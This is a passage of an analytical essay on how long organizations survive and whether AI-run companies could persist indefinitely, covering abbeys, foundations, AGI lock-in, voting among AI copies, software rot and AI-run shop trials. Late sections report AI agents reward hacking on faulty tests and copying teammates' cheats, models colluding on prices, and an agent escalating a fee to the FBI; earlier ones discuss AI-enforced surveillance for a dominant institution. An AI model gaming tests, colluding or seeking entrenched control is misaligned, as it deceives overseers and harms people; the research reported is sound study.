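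Companies run by blood heirs also did better than those with no founding family, unlike in the Danish and American studies of succession. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that adoption replaces the least able sons and that the threat of it makes the others work harder.

Their study measures profit, however, and these companies rarely disappeared, whoever ran them. Only 126 of roughly 1,400 left the stock exchange between 1970 and 2000, or about 0.3 percent a year, compared with the 5.8 percent that Daepp and colleagues estimated for North America. Founding families were involved in only about a third of the companies, so adopted heirs can't explain most of the difference. It probably mattered more that hostile takeovers were rare in Japan and that banks often supported struggling borrowers.

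### Companies that foundations own

An industrial foundation is a non-profit body that owns a business, such as Bosch or Rolex. The founder gives it the shares irrevocably. Nobody can inherit the foundation or sell it for personal gain, and its charter usually makes preserving the company its main purpose.

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 Danish companies owned by foundations in 2003 with about 50,000 others, using data up to 2012. They estimated that 30 percent of foundation-owned companies survive past the age of 40, compared with 10 percent of the others. If yearly mortality were constant, it would be 3.0 percent for the foundation-owned companies and 5.8 percent for the others, giving half-lives of 23 and 12 years. At the lower rate, about one company in 400 would reach the age of 200.

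Part of the gap arises because foundations receive companies that have already survived their riskiest years. Suppose an entrepreneur starts a company in 1930 and plans to leave it to a foundation in 1960. If the company fails in 1950, it never becomes foundation-owned, and its failure is counted among companies without foundation owners.

Thomsen and colleagues also compared yearly closures, adjusting for size, profits and industry. Foundation-owned companies had about 36 percent lower odds of disappearing than other companies. The difference from family-owned companies was smaller and could be due to chance. Foundation-owned companies also carried less debt, with shareholders' equity averaging 52 percent of assets, compared with 42 percent at other companies. Lower debt helps a company survive a bad year, and any patient owner could choose to borrow less.

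A foundation also has no shareholders who can replace a poor board. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) describes this form of ownership as financially sustainable but warns that it depends on a climate of good governance, which nobody can take for granted.

### Benedictine abbeys

The best evidence on very long survival comes from monasteries, because historians have records of the ones that closed. In *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys*, Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2008) collected data on all 133 Benedictine abbeys for men that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. They ignored the years before 1000 and any temporary closures, and counted an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two institutions. This gave 150 institutions with an average lifespan of 463 years.

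A candidate for a Benedictine abbey lives there for a few months, spends a year on probation and takes temporary vows for three years before the monks decide whether to admit him for life. The monks elect the abbot and vote on important business matters. Benedictines from outside the abbey also inspect it periodically, which can expose an abbot and monks who are enriching themselves together.

Of the 150 institutions, 17 percent were still open in 2008 and 4 percent had closed voluntarily. Outside forces, mainly the Reformation and later seizures by the state, closed 53 percent. The other 26 percent ended through internal failings, including mismanagement, loss of control to outsiders, and conversion into a collegiate church, whose members could own private property.

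These figures allow a rough estimate of how much human failings shortened the abbeys' lives. The abbeys existed for about 69,000 years in total, and about 125 of them closed, 40 through internal failings. The yearly risk of closure was therefore about 0.18 percent, of which internal failings account for about 0.06 percentage points. Removing those failings entirely would raise an abbey's expected life from about 560 years to about 820, a large gain but still far from indefinite survival.

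Many of the abbeys closed in waves, a pattern that a constant yearly risk doesn't capture. In 1802 and 1803, the Bavarian state dissolved nearly all its monasteries, whether or not they were well run. Rost and colleagues acknowledge that an abbey's wealth or poor reputation may have helped turn politicians against it, so internal and external causes are hard to separate.

Rost and colleagues credit the abbeys' long lives to their governance, but they had no comparison group of similar abbeys without elections or inspections. Land and widespread religious belief could explain much of that longevity. Their data do show that an organization can keep the risk from its own members very low for centuries and remain vulnerable to governments. An AI-run company with no internal failings would face the same danger, unless it could influence the government or defend itself.

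### Universities and the Catholic Church

The Catholic Church counts Leo XIV as its 267th pope, so popes have reigned for about seven and a half years on average. The Church has long been able to replace its leader without losing its property, partly because its priests do not marry and so leave no legitimate children to claim it.

The Church and the oldest universities have had three advantages that most companies lack. Endowments give them income from property even when they earn little else. Legal privileges have protected them from rivals. Oxford and Cambridge were the only lasting universities in England until about 1830, partly because medieval kings closed new ones at Northampton and Stamford. Demand for degrees, weddings and funerals also changes slowly, whereas products such as the 14-inch disk drive have become obsolete.

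Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions that had existed by 1520 and still had similar functions and unbroken histories. About 70 of them were universities. But his list includes only survivors, and many universities have closed. The historian Walter Rüegg counted 143 universities in Europe in 1789 and only 83 in 1815, after the French Revolution and the Napoleonic Wars.

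### Lessons from survivors

Books and articles about old companies often focus on traits the survivors share. For example, *What Japan's Oldest Businesses Can Teach Us About Longevity* (Vogel, 2026) points to patience, values and commitment to stakeholders. These traits may well help, but studying survivors alone can't show that they do.

Suppose 10,000 businesses opened in 1700, and families owned 9,000 of them. If 100 still exist and families own 90, family ownership made no difference to survival, because 1 percent of both groups lasted. A researcher would need records of the failed businesses to know this, and without them might conclude from the 90 surviving family businesses that family ownership helps a business last.

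Kongo Gumi would have appeared in any such study before 2006, when it failed despite what Ancient Origins describes as strong leadership, a stable industry and flexibility in a crisis.

### Whether there are too many old firms

Japan had more than 45,000 companies at least a century old in 2024, according to Nomura (2025). Daepp and colleagues' extrapolation from a constant 10 percent hazard allowed for a tenth as many in the whole world. A lower constant hazard could explain the number of century-old companies, but it could not also explain the very oldest ones.

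In 2016 Japan had 28,972 businesses that were more than 100 years old and 3,343 that were about 150 or older. If the number of new businesses had been steady, the drop between those ages would imply a hazard of about 4.3 percent a year. At that rate, practically none of the 3,343 would reach 1,000 years, but the Asia Business Daily counts 11 that have. For 11 to survive that long, the hazard after 150 years would have to average only about 0.7 percent a year.

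This does not prove that companies become safer with age, because a small group may have been unusually safe from the start, as with the fragile and robust firms discussed earlier. Some founding dates are also legends. The number of new businesses varied over time, so the 4.3 percent figure is too high if more businesses opened after 1868 than before. Years in which many companies were founded still affect the count. *From Textiles to Manga* reports that 2,371 Japanese companies turn 100 in 2026 alone.

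### Old age without dominance

Most very old companies have little power. Japan for Sustainability's *Over 22,000 Japanese Companies Boast Histories of 100 Years or More* (2011) reports that only 347 of the 22,219 century-old companies known in 2010, or 1.6 percent, were listed on a stock exchange. Sake brewers, traditional inns and kimono shops are common among the oldest. Some century-old companies are large, though. Nomura found that 182 of the 1,698 companies in TOPIX, a broad index of the Tokyo stock market, were founded before 1925.

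Organizations that have survived for centuries have not steadily accumulated wealth. Kongo Gumi went bankrupt in 2006 after 1,428 years. If it had started with the equivalent of $1,000 and grown by 2 percent a year, it would have been worth about $1.9 quadrillion by then, more than all the wealth in the world. To sustain even slow growth for that long, an organization has to avoid nearly every war, confiscation, bad investment and generous payment to its owners.

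No organization seems to have been both very old and continuously dominant. Stora's mine produced perhaps two-thirds of Europe's copper at its peak in the seventeenth century, but Stora Enso doesn't dominate any market to that extent today. Japan's imperial family has kept its throne for well over a thousand years, but military rulers held most of the real power from the late twelfth century until 1868. Both organizations survived after losing their dominance, so an AI-run organization could also persist indefinitely and still lose its power.

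The Catholic Church comes closest to an exception. It has been influential for more than 1,500 years and still has over a billion members. But it lost much of northern Europe in the Reformation, governments seized many of its lands, and in 1870 Italian troops captured Rome and ended the pope's rule over central Italy.

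## Copying in place of succession: the case for indefinite persistence

Some companies are much more efficient than others in the same industry, and the gaps can last for years. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen asks why the best companies haven't cloned themselves and taken over every market. A modest advantage would be enough. If one kind of company started with 1 percent of a market and grew 10 percent a year faster than the rest, it would hold half the market after about 48 years.

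Gwern argues that evolution requires variation, selection and replication, and that companies lack replication. They differ from one another, and markets remove some of them, but they can't reproduce what makes them work. A bacterium divides into two nearly identical bacteria, but when a company spins off a division, the new company may have none of its parent's strengths, because these depended on particular people working together. This fits Ma and colleagues' suggestion that retailers find it hard to spread efficiency across many shops.

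Companies face the same difficulty over time, because as staff leave, they have to reproduce their way of working in the replacements. Gwern thinks many companies fail at this and become sluggish. The ability to make exact copies could therefore help a company survive as well as expand. However, Gwern doesn't measure how much companies lose through turnover, and the roughly flat risk of exit among listed companies suggests the loss is slow or something offsets it.

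### Copying staff and merging what they learn

Patel applies Gwern's idea to companies run by AI in *What fully automated firms will look like*. A company with one outstanding AI engineer could run thousands of copies, all with the same skill and judgement. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together and give each copy a different project. Spending $50 million to train an AI in a narrow specialty would be absurd for one worker, but spread over 10,000 copies it would come to $5,000 each.

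Patel also expects AI workers to merge what they learn. He imagines a central AI executive that sends out specialized copies of itself and absorbs what they learned from customers and engineering decisions. The central AI would already have the kind of unwritten knowledge that a company loses when a human expert resigns. The company could then select among its departments by giving more money and computing power to those that did best.

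Patel has only 25 percent confidence in this picture. Copies of one executive also have the same blind spots, a drawback that he doesn't stress. In March's simulation, an organization stopped learning once all its members agreed.

Patel doesn't think one company would inevitably absorb the economy. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because arranging every task through the market is costly, so cheaper communication inside companies should make them larger. But Patel, following Gwern, thinks a company's internal plans need an outside check, which profits and losses provide. Bankruptcy is a very crude check because it doesn't reveal which of a company's decisions was the mistake, but it is hard to game. A very large company partly sheltered from it could go on copying a bad manager for years.

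Rivals could copy excellent workers too, so Patel expects companies to compete instead on data and designs that others can't obtain. General Motors might match Tesla's engineers, for example, but it would still lack the data from Tesla's cars.

### How much longer a company would last

Copying could spare a young company the damage that a founder's death does, but the company could still fail for other reasons. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. If human causes add λₕ to the yearly hazard and all other causes add λₒ, the chance of surviving t years is

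S(t) = exp(−(λₕ + λₒ)t).

Suppose the total hazard is 0.07 per year, which is within the range of estimates for listed companies, and that human causes make up half of it. No study has measured that share, so one half is only an illustration. Removing the human causes would raise the chance of surviving a century from about 0.1 percent to 3 percent. Out of 500 companies, about 15 would last that long, compared with probably one or none before.

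| Share of the hazard removed | Remaining hazard per year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 10 years | 0.09% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 0.035 | 20 years | 3% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 0.007 | 99 years | 50% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 0.0007 | 990 years | 93% | 50% |

To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the company would have to cut its annual hazard to about 0.0007, which means removing 99 percent of its original risk. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the hazard would have to be 1,000 times smaller still.

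Half may be too high a share for human causes. Internal failings explained only about a third of the closures of Benedictine abbeys. The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of cause are independent, so it could understate or overstate the benefit of removing human weaknesses. A better-managed company might also cope better with new technology, which would reduce λₒ too. But if its rivals also became AI-run and λₒ doubled to 0.07, the company would be no safer than before. AI-run companies might also decay in new ways. The economist Robin Hanson argues that complex systems in general tend to rot.

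### An institution designed to last

To last for thousands of years, an organization would have to remove almost every cause of failure. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that this will become technologically possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think an institution built on AGI could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They make few claims about whether anyone will build such an institution. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, republished the paper in 2023.

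Finnveden and colleagues list foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, rebellion, and new technologies that favour new values as reasons governments have been unstable in the past. They argue that each of these could disappear. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI systems need not age, and a regime with automated security forces would not depend on human supporters. Once society had invented everything important, new technology would no longer destabilise it.

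Even for governments, it is unclear how much the death of leaders matters. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan's argument about succession under dictators, but they also cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if people didn't age. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways before they die of old age.

The next premise is that an institution could store its goals without losing any detail. Written constitutions leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a modern dilemma. An institution with AGI could instead preserve a whole artificial mind that understood its goals, and consult it about new cases. Computers can correct small random errors by keeping several copies of the data and using the version that most copies agree on. The chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the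 number of copies.

Long computations also need protection, because a single error can spread to later steps. The institution can run each step on several machines and pass on the most common result. The hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a computation of a trillion steps needs about twice as much per step as one of a million. This method works only if errors are independent. A meteor that destroys a computer destroys every copy on it, so the institution would also keep copies in many places.

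An AI has to learn about the world to be useful, and what it learns might change its goals, even if it is stored perfectly and the computer makes no errors. Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution regularly reset its AI systems to a thoroughly tested state. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it only the relevant facts and ask for its judgement. It could also give several copies the same evidence in different orders, to check that the order makes no difference.

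Some jobs take too long for frequent resets. A research AI might need months to understand a problem, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest that copies with less exposure to the problem supervise the AI and approve each new design. A company could use the same methods, and could keep customer records separate from the AI so that a reset wouldn't erase them. But it might still lose skills the AI had gained through experience. The company also couldn't use resets to determine whether a newer AI model shares the old one's goals, because the new model was never in the tested state.

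### Majority votes among copies

Finnveden and colleagues also suggest letting many copies judge a question separately and following the majority. Suppose five copies each have a 10 percent chance of error, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if at least three copies are wrong, which has probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

Voting would cut the error rate from 10 percent to about 0.9 percent. But copies of one model have the same training, so a question that misleads one may mislead them all. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with a "shared failure", a condition that changes every voter's chance of error at once.

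For example, suppose that in 5 percent of cases a shared blind spot makes every copy wrong, and that in all other cases each copy errs independently 5.3 percent of the time. Each copy is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall. A majority of five is now wrong 5.1 percent of the time, and adding copies cannot bring that below 5 percent. If the copies shared all their errors, the majority would be wrong 10 percent of the time, so voting would not help.

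*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula. If each of N voters is right with probability p, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of the share of correct votes is

p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

When ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, but otherwise it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. In the blind-spot example ρ is about 0.47, so by this measure a million copies are only about as informative as two independent voters.

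Tests of current AI models show that shared errors are common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. Weaker models in the vote must explain some of that gap. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

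Those were 15 different models, and copies of a single model would probably share even more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying design. But buying models from several companies may not reduce shared errors much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI models that judge other models' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

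Voting can still remove errors that vary from one attempt to the next. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which taking the most common of one model's repeated answers raised its score on a mathematics test by 17.9 percentage points. Finnveden and colleagues recommend using voting to counter drift that is "effectively random", and would give the copies slightly different backgrounds. The institution would have to rely on testing and supervision to catch a change that affects every copy in the same way.

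Testing can also miss problems, because an AI might behave badly only in situations that its testers couldn't simulate, such as one that develops over many years. Finnveden and colleagues suggest closer supervision in such cases, along with tools that read an AI's internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but they can't rule out every source. They are more confident about storing goals and defending against outsiders.

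### Dominance as a condition

Finnveden and colleagues claim the longest persistence for an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, for instance because most of the world's major powers agreed to create it. Its loyal AI systems could far outnumber both people and disloyal AIs, and it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop any serious threat.

When they wrote, they estimated that renting computing power comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, so having one AI watch one person day and night would have cost about $88,000 a year. They cite estimates that computing prices have fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. After another decade at those rates, the surveillance would cost between about $300 and $15,000 a year. They also doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone this closely.

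Natural disasters would be a minor threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the risk of natural disasters ending human civilization is about 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in a million per year. They expect an AI civilization to be safer still, since disease would not affect it and it could store enough energy to survive years without sunlight. They consider alien civilizations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources the most serious exceptions.

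The argument about stable goals also relies partly on dominance. A dominant institution could use AI that was slow and expensive but well understood, because it could forbid everyone else from using anything better. It could also halt research in philosophy or technology if new ideas threatened its goals. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability over millions of years because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation. But a company that stopped improving its products would lose its customers to rivals. For an ordinary company, the argument mainly supports the claim that copying and resetting could protect its goals and skills from internal decay. The company would still face most of the competitive risk in λₒ.

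A company is also unlikely to become dominant, according to Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026), which considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. It ranks a private company as less likely to do so than a government or group of governments, because the company's home government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company and can take it over by force.

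Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* offers one possible way around this obstacle. It suggests that a company or country with a temporary technological lead could claim unowned resources in the solar system. Those resources might include a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, enough to outgrow every rival without a war. But a company could do this only if its government allowed it or couldn't stop it.

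### Objections to lock-in

People have often tried to make their values or institutions permanent, and they have nearly always failed. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (May 2026), Hutchinson wrote that the effects of human actions tend to "wash out", often within years. She agreed that AI might let dictators live forever, but noted that new technologies have often shifted the balance of power and that advanced AI would bring unusually rapid technological change.

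The philosopher William MacAskill answers this kind of objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while but always comes to rest. Values have changed partly because people die and can't fully control what the next generation believes, and advanced technology could remove both limits. This is a good reason not to assume that the future will be as changeable as the past. But the ball stops because of friction, and it is less certain that anything comparable will slow political and economic change.

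Forethought's researchers nevertheless consider lock-in fairly likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) judges that lock-in this century is at least as likely as human extinction. Replying to Hutchinson, MacAskill gave a more than 50 percent chance that some event by 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilization, and a somewhat lower chance that one will do so predictably. Both judgements are about civilization as a whole. Values, which MacAskill cares about more than organizations, could persist for a very long time even if the organizations that promoted them were replaced.

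Competition between societies is another reason to doubt lock-in. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, argues that technology could greatly reduce several causes of change, including death, natural disasters and a government's limited control over its own territory. But he sees no particular reason for technology to stop societies from attacking one another. He suggests that such attacks might end anyway if the first society to develop advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space were much easier to defend than to attack. None of these would protect a company from a rival with a better product.

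Even a dominant institution would probably not be very stable at first, but MacAskill argues that it wouldn't have to be, because it could reach what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who were secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on.

This works only if the risk of failure falls quickly enough. Suppose the leaders have a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first 10 years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the chance of losing power stays at 10 percent per period, they have a 35 percent chance of lasting through ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly lose power eventually. If they halve that chance each period, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

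## Whether organizations without human staff also decay

Even an AI preserved exactly by copying and error correction becomes outdated as the world changes. Suppose an AI-run retailer relies on thousands of facts about suppliers, prices and regulations, and 5 percent of the facts that are still true go out of date each year. After twenty years, only 36 percent of the facts in a perfect copy of the original system would still be true. The retailer therefore has to keep changing its system, and Robin Hanson thinks complex systems wear out because they are repeatedly changed.

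### Hanson's claim that complex systems rot

Hanson hypothesizes that a system that adapts to one setting tends to become more fragile and harder to adapt to the next. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he applies this to firms, empires, legal systems, software and brains. A car can last indefinitely if its owner keeps replacing the worn parts, because each part comes out separately, but a firm that has adapted many times rarely has such separable parts. Programmers can slow the decay of old code by reorganizing it, but Hanson thinks they can stop it only in small, simple systems, in stable surroundings, or at enormous cost.

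This kind of decay doesn't require human staff. Hanson notes that machine learning systems trained in one field are usually harder to train in a very different one. He also suspects that people who expect an eternal superintelligent mind haven't thought enough about rot.

Hanson thinks maintenance gradually makes software worse, but the computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (Lemire, 2015). He distinguishes Hanson's claim from "bit rot", in which a program stops working because nobody has updated it to match newer systems, a problem that maintenance cures. His counterexample is open-source software, which anyone may read and modify. Linux began as a way to run the Unix operating system on 386 PCs, an early type of personal computer. After years of heavy updating, it runs much of the internet and forms the basis of Android. Lemire argues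 that if old software grew inflexible, every start-up would have to rewrite it before using it.

Hanson replied in *Why Does Software Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, by separating content from architecture. Content is whatever people can easily add or change without altering the rest of the system, and architecture is everything else. The more content a system accumulates, the harder its architecture is to change. Hanson thinks Lemire's examples grew old and large because their architecture suited a stable problem and could stay the same. The reply is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because almost any long-lived program can count as having had a stable problem. Linux's move from PCs to phones, for example, looks like a big change of setting.

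The difference between content and architecture matters most when a newcomer can start from scratch. Suppose 1,000 parts of a retailer's software are written for a single currency, and each takes two days to change, so adding a second currency takes 2,000 days of work. A newcomer that needs only 200 parts, at five days each, can build a system for both currencies in 1,000 days. If AI made both companies' programming 100 times faster, the retailer would need 20 days and the newcomer 10. The retailer would still take twice as long, but a ten-day delay would rarely ruin it.

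Hanson grants that some generalist species are a clear exception to rot, because they have kept their ability to adapt over immense periods, although specialized species seem to go extinct more easily. If every species had lost this ability at a similar rate, life would eventually have died out. He doubts that a way to prevent rot without much sacrifice ever evolved, because it would probably have evolved in individual organisms too, and they still age. More likely, the surviving lineages gave up a lot to stay adaptable, while lineages that avoided this sacrifice did well for a time and then died out.

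A company that made this investment could lose to less adaptable rivals long before it benefited. The exception also fits the weaker form of the persistence argument, in which individual AI-run companies could decay and close, as organisms do, while AI-run companies as a class carried on.

### Measurements of ageing software

*The half-life of code & the ship of Theseus* (2016) measured how long lines of code last in open-source projects. In Git, a program that tracks changes to code, 40 percent of lines were still there after ten years. An exponential curve fitted to the data gave a half-life of about six years, which would leave only 31 percent after ten, so old lines disappeared more slowly than the curve predicts. They may have lasted because they worked well, or because so much other code depended on them that nobody dared to change them, and only the second explanation would support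 Hanson.

Researchers have also studied when programmers abandon whole projects. The Shape of Code describes a survival model of open-source research software that counts a project as abandoned after six months without changes. But programmers can abandon an adaptable program because their funding ends. A direct test of Hanson's hypothesis would compare how much work the same kind of change takes in young and old systems.

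### Vending machines, simulated and real

Much of the evidence on AI-run businesses comes from Andon Labs, which The Washington Times (2026) describes as an AI safety start-up founded in 2023 that has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Its Vending-Bench test puts an AI model in charge of a simulated vending machine for a long period. Some runs broke down in strange ways. In one, Anthropic's model Claude tried to report a $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Andon Labs' founders say having a very long record of events in view can drive an agent into a "meltdown loop".

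According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version lasts a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. IntuitionLabs reports that leading models earned thousands of dollars in the original simulation, where the human baseline was $844. But Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy could make about $63,000 in the newer one.

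Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on an August 2026 simulation in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, about 18 percent of the $63,000 estimate, though competition probably reduced all three models' earnings. The models also tried to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed.

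AI agents had more trouble with real customers. In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small office shop in an experiment called Project Vend. IntuitionLabs attributes the shop's early losses to a discount scheme and other errors. Futurism reports that AI agents at the *Wall Street Journal* started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters there also manipulated the system into giving away all its stock.

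Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concludes that its agents were clearly not ready to manage businesses on their own. The agents struggled with long-term planning and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna expected to make one within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. It chooses the products and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It also hired two full-time workers, but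 Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate report that $60,000 of the money was left by September and that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. One clerk said he felt almost as if he were running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended.

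Luna also depended on people when it first dismissed a worker. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has an agent named Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. The café opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Mona hired two baristas, and the café took in more than $4,000 in its first fourteen days, as PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports. A start-up paid $317 of that to have a pastry named after it for three months.

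Mona was much worse at ordering supplies. It bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026). *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) also lists 3,000 rubber gloves, and bread orders that were sometimes too large and sometimes too late. An Andon Labs employee blamed Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once an old order fell outside that window, Mona no longer had access to it.

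An AI manager that never resigns can therefore still lose knowledge the business needs. Better record-keeping might solve this problem, so these lapses are stronger evidence that the technology is immature than that decay is inevitable.

The café has lost most of its money. In June, it had 18,486 kronor left of an initial 300,000 (about $28,000), according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) gives a smaller starting budget, just over $21,000, and says that much of the spending went on one-time setup costs. But the café was still struggling in November, with fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the AI alone cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026).

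### Who paid the losses

Both the shop and the café depend on sponsors. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Andon Labs will cover the shop's rent and operations for three years. It is unclear how the two divide the bill, because Axios calls Andon Labs an arm of Anthropic, while the Washington Times describes it as a start-up that has partnered with several AI companies. The Stockholm café was losing at least 715 kronor a day when Nextgov/FCW visited, enough to use up its remaining money within 26 days. It was still open five months later, so unless trading improved sharply, someone must have added money, most likely Andon Labs.

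A subsidized business closes when its sponsor stops funding it, which may be long before or long after an independent business would have run out of money. Its survival therefore can't show that it could support itself. Early losses don't show that it would fail either, since many human-run start-ups also spend their investors' money for years.

Skyfall AI's businesses are a better test of whether AI can keep a business going, because they had customers before the AI took over. Skyfall originally planned to buy one company that sells software as an online service (Hemmadi, *Skyfall AI wants to buy a small tech business*, 2026). It has bought three businesses, but the mixed early results described earlier cover only revenue, so it is unclear whether any of them made a profit after paying for the AI. Skyfall's investors, who include Inovia Capital and Garage Capital (BetaKit, *They helped pioneer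 deep learning in Canada*, 2026), bear much of the risk. Skyfall won't say how much they have invested.

### Cheating without private interests

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that AI agents can undermine an organization's rules without the private stakes that drive influence activities among human staff. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of which used a single OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

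Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The table gives the main model's results from several experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
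| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Vaid suggests that agents took acceptance by the system as permission to cheat. Even without a cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 when the instructions left that sentence out. But agents could also learn a working method from the record, which helps explain why many copied cheats that the system had rejected.

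The agents had no salary or department to protect. Their training may have given them a strong tendency to pass tests, which could have an effect similar to ambition's. Still, this kind of failure does not require human self-interest. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than after, so a company that checks work automatically could turn one mistake into common practice before anyone objects.

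Cheating spread quickly but did not always last. Vaid planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds, but no agent cheated when the networks moved to a second problem. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39 and 32 percent. Replacing agents may therefore remove much of the damage, provided the bad example doesn't remain in the shared record.

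Susceptibility also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models are more susceptible may depend on the task.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating can also start by itself. A forum post by skybrian, *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, quotes a paper on 100 agents that worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. Cheating began when they reached the harder conjectures. Some agents complained, but nobody was monitoring the complaint box.

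### What trials of a few months can show

A short trial can detect decay that happens fast, such as forgotten orders or cheating that spreads within a few rounds, but it provides very little evidence about the yearly risk of closure. Suppose five AI-run businesses each operate for five months without subsidy and none closes. Their combined operating time is 2.08 years. With a constant hazard λ, the chance of seeing no closures is exp(−2.08λ), which stays above 5 percent until λ reaches about 1.44 per year. The trial would therefore be compatible with a half-life of only about six months.

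Researchers would need about 52 business-years without a closure to rule out, by the same standard, a hazard as high as the 0.058 per year estimated for listed companies. They could get these in six months by running 104 businesses at once, but this would measure the risk only in the first six months of a business's life. If Hanson is right, the risk rises later, after a company has adapted many times and its architecture has become hard to change.

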